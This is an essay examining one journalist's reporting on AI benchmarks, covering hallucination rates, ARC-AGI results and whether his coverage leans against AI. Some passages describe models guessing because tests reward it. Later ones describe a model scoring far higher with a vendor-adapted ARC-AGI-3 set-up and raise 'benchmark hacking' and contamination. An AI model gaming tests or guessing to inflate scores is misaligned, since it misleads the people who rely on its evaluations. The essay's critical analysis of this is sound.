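Apple's paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 had a real weakness at long, exact procedures without tools. "Damning" is too strong a word for that. Tangermann could hardly have anticipated the replies to the paper, and the unsolvable puzzles were Apple's mistake, but he could have caught the errors about training and overthinking when he published his article.

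### Do newer models hallucinate more?

To support the idea that AI was heading the wrong way, Tangermann added that benchmarks had shown the latest reasoning models to be "more prone to hallucinating, not less". He didn't name the benchmarks, but he probably meant PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, which Futurism had covered in April 2025. That report has no byline, so it can't be credited to Tangermann. It gave hallucination rates of 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini, and said o3's rate was roughly double that of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

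The numbers are correct, but OpenAI's system card for the two models, published that month, also gives their accuracy, which Futurism left out. The first two columns below come from the card. The other two are calculated from them, assuming the card's figures are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
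| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. The table supports this. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A user who checks every answer might prefer o3, but one who doesn't would be much safer with o1. OpenAI's explanation isn't a full defence, though, because o3 was also less reliable when it did answer. o4-mini was worse than o1 in every way that matters, which OpenAI attributed to its size.

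Willison (2025) thought the result interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. In a sentence in June, Tangermann went further than the headlines by extending the claim from two models by one company to a whole generation of models.

He repeated the claim in September 2025, in *OpenAI Realizes It Made a Terrible Mistake*, writing that experts had found hallucination to be "getting worse as AI models get more capable". By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which hallucinated much less in the company's tests. Tangermann mentioned this, but only to say that "users were left largely unimpressed", which doesn't show how often the model hallucinates.

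The rest of that article is the best explanation of a technical point in his coverage of tests. OpenAI's researchers had argued that models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Tangermann explained clearly why such a test rewards guessing. He could have added an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

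More recent figures show no consistent trend. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59 percent. That isn't directly comparable with o3's 33 percent, because Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On that definition, o3's PersonQA results would give a rate of about 80 percent (of every 41 questions it didn't get right, it answered 33 wrong), and o1's about 30 percent. The two tests also use different questions, so even the converted figures can't be used to rank o3 against Astra.

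Comparisons within the same test are safer. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put the hallucination rate at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's overall gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Frontier models differ so widely that the rate probably depends more on how a company trains its model to handle doubt than on how capable the model is. Tangermann was right that hallucination is still a serious problem, but it does not simply get worse as models advance.

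### Had AI "hit a wall"?

Tangermann posed this as a question, and the answer turned out to be no. He said the Apple paper might be "yet another canary in the coalmine".

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, the month before Tangermann's article, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

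Good scores need checking as much as bad ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced 99.9 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it that November, the model scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Nadella's phrase "benchmark hacking" may be too harsh for this, but 30 points is a large difference for a set-up to make. Contamination also remains a problem. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private, to prevent gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, because models had nearly saturated it. Still, even a score of 70.3 percent shows that progress has not stalled, since frontier models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026.

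An open problem in mathematics is better evidence, because there is no existing answer for a model to memorise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The company's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, disclosed that month, may turn out to solve another, but outsiders had not yet checked it when it was disclosed.

Fifteen months earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been going wrong within the first 50 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi. Success in mathematics doesn't show how a current model would do on Apple's puzzles, which had to be solved without tools. But Tangermann ended his article with Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and any such barriers did not keep AI from helping with problems mathematicians had long failed to solve.

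### Is he harder on good scores than on bad ones?

Only three known articles by Tangermann deal mainly with tests or research papers. Two are discussed above, and the third is *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes*, from September 2024. OpenAI had said that its first reasoning model, o1-preview, "performs similarly to PhD students" on difficult science benchmarks. Tangermann contrasted this claim with mistakes found by early testers, who had seen the model miscount letters. The mistakes were real, but they don't contradict the score. Language models read text in tokens rather than letter by letter, so a model can be poor at spelling and still be good at physics.

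In all three articles, Tangermann met good news with an objection. He countered the benchmark claim for o1-preview with the letter counting, and GPT-5's lower hallucination rate with users' dissatisfaction. He was less critical of bad news. He twice reported the rise in hallucination without saying what the test measured, and his two clearest misreadings of the Apple paper both made it seem bleaker. With GPT-5, he wanted real-world confirmation of OpenAI's claims but accepted Lifland's remark about the coding tests as it stood.

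Apple's motive is the main exception, and it is an important one, because there he gave readers a reason to doubt a negative result.

Three articles are too few to establish a bias. If Tangermann were equally likely to lean either way, all three would lean against AI one time in eight by chance. They also come from a site with a sceptical slant, and an editor may have assigned the stories or cut them. Some of the imbalance is justified, because the favourable scores came from OpenAI, which was selling the models, and a reporter should be harder on a seller's figures than on an outsider's. It would be fairer to judge him on how he treats a good result from someone with nothing to sell, but none of the three articles contains one.
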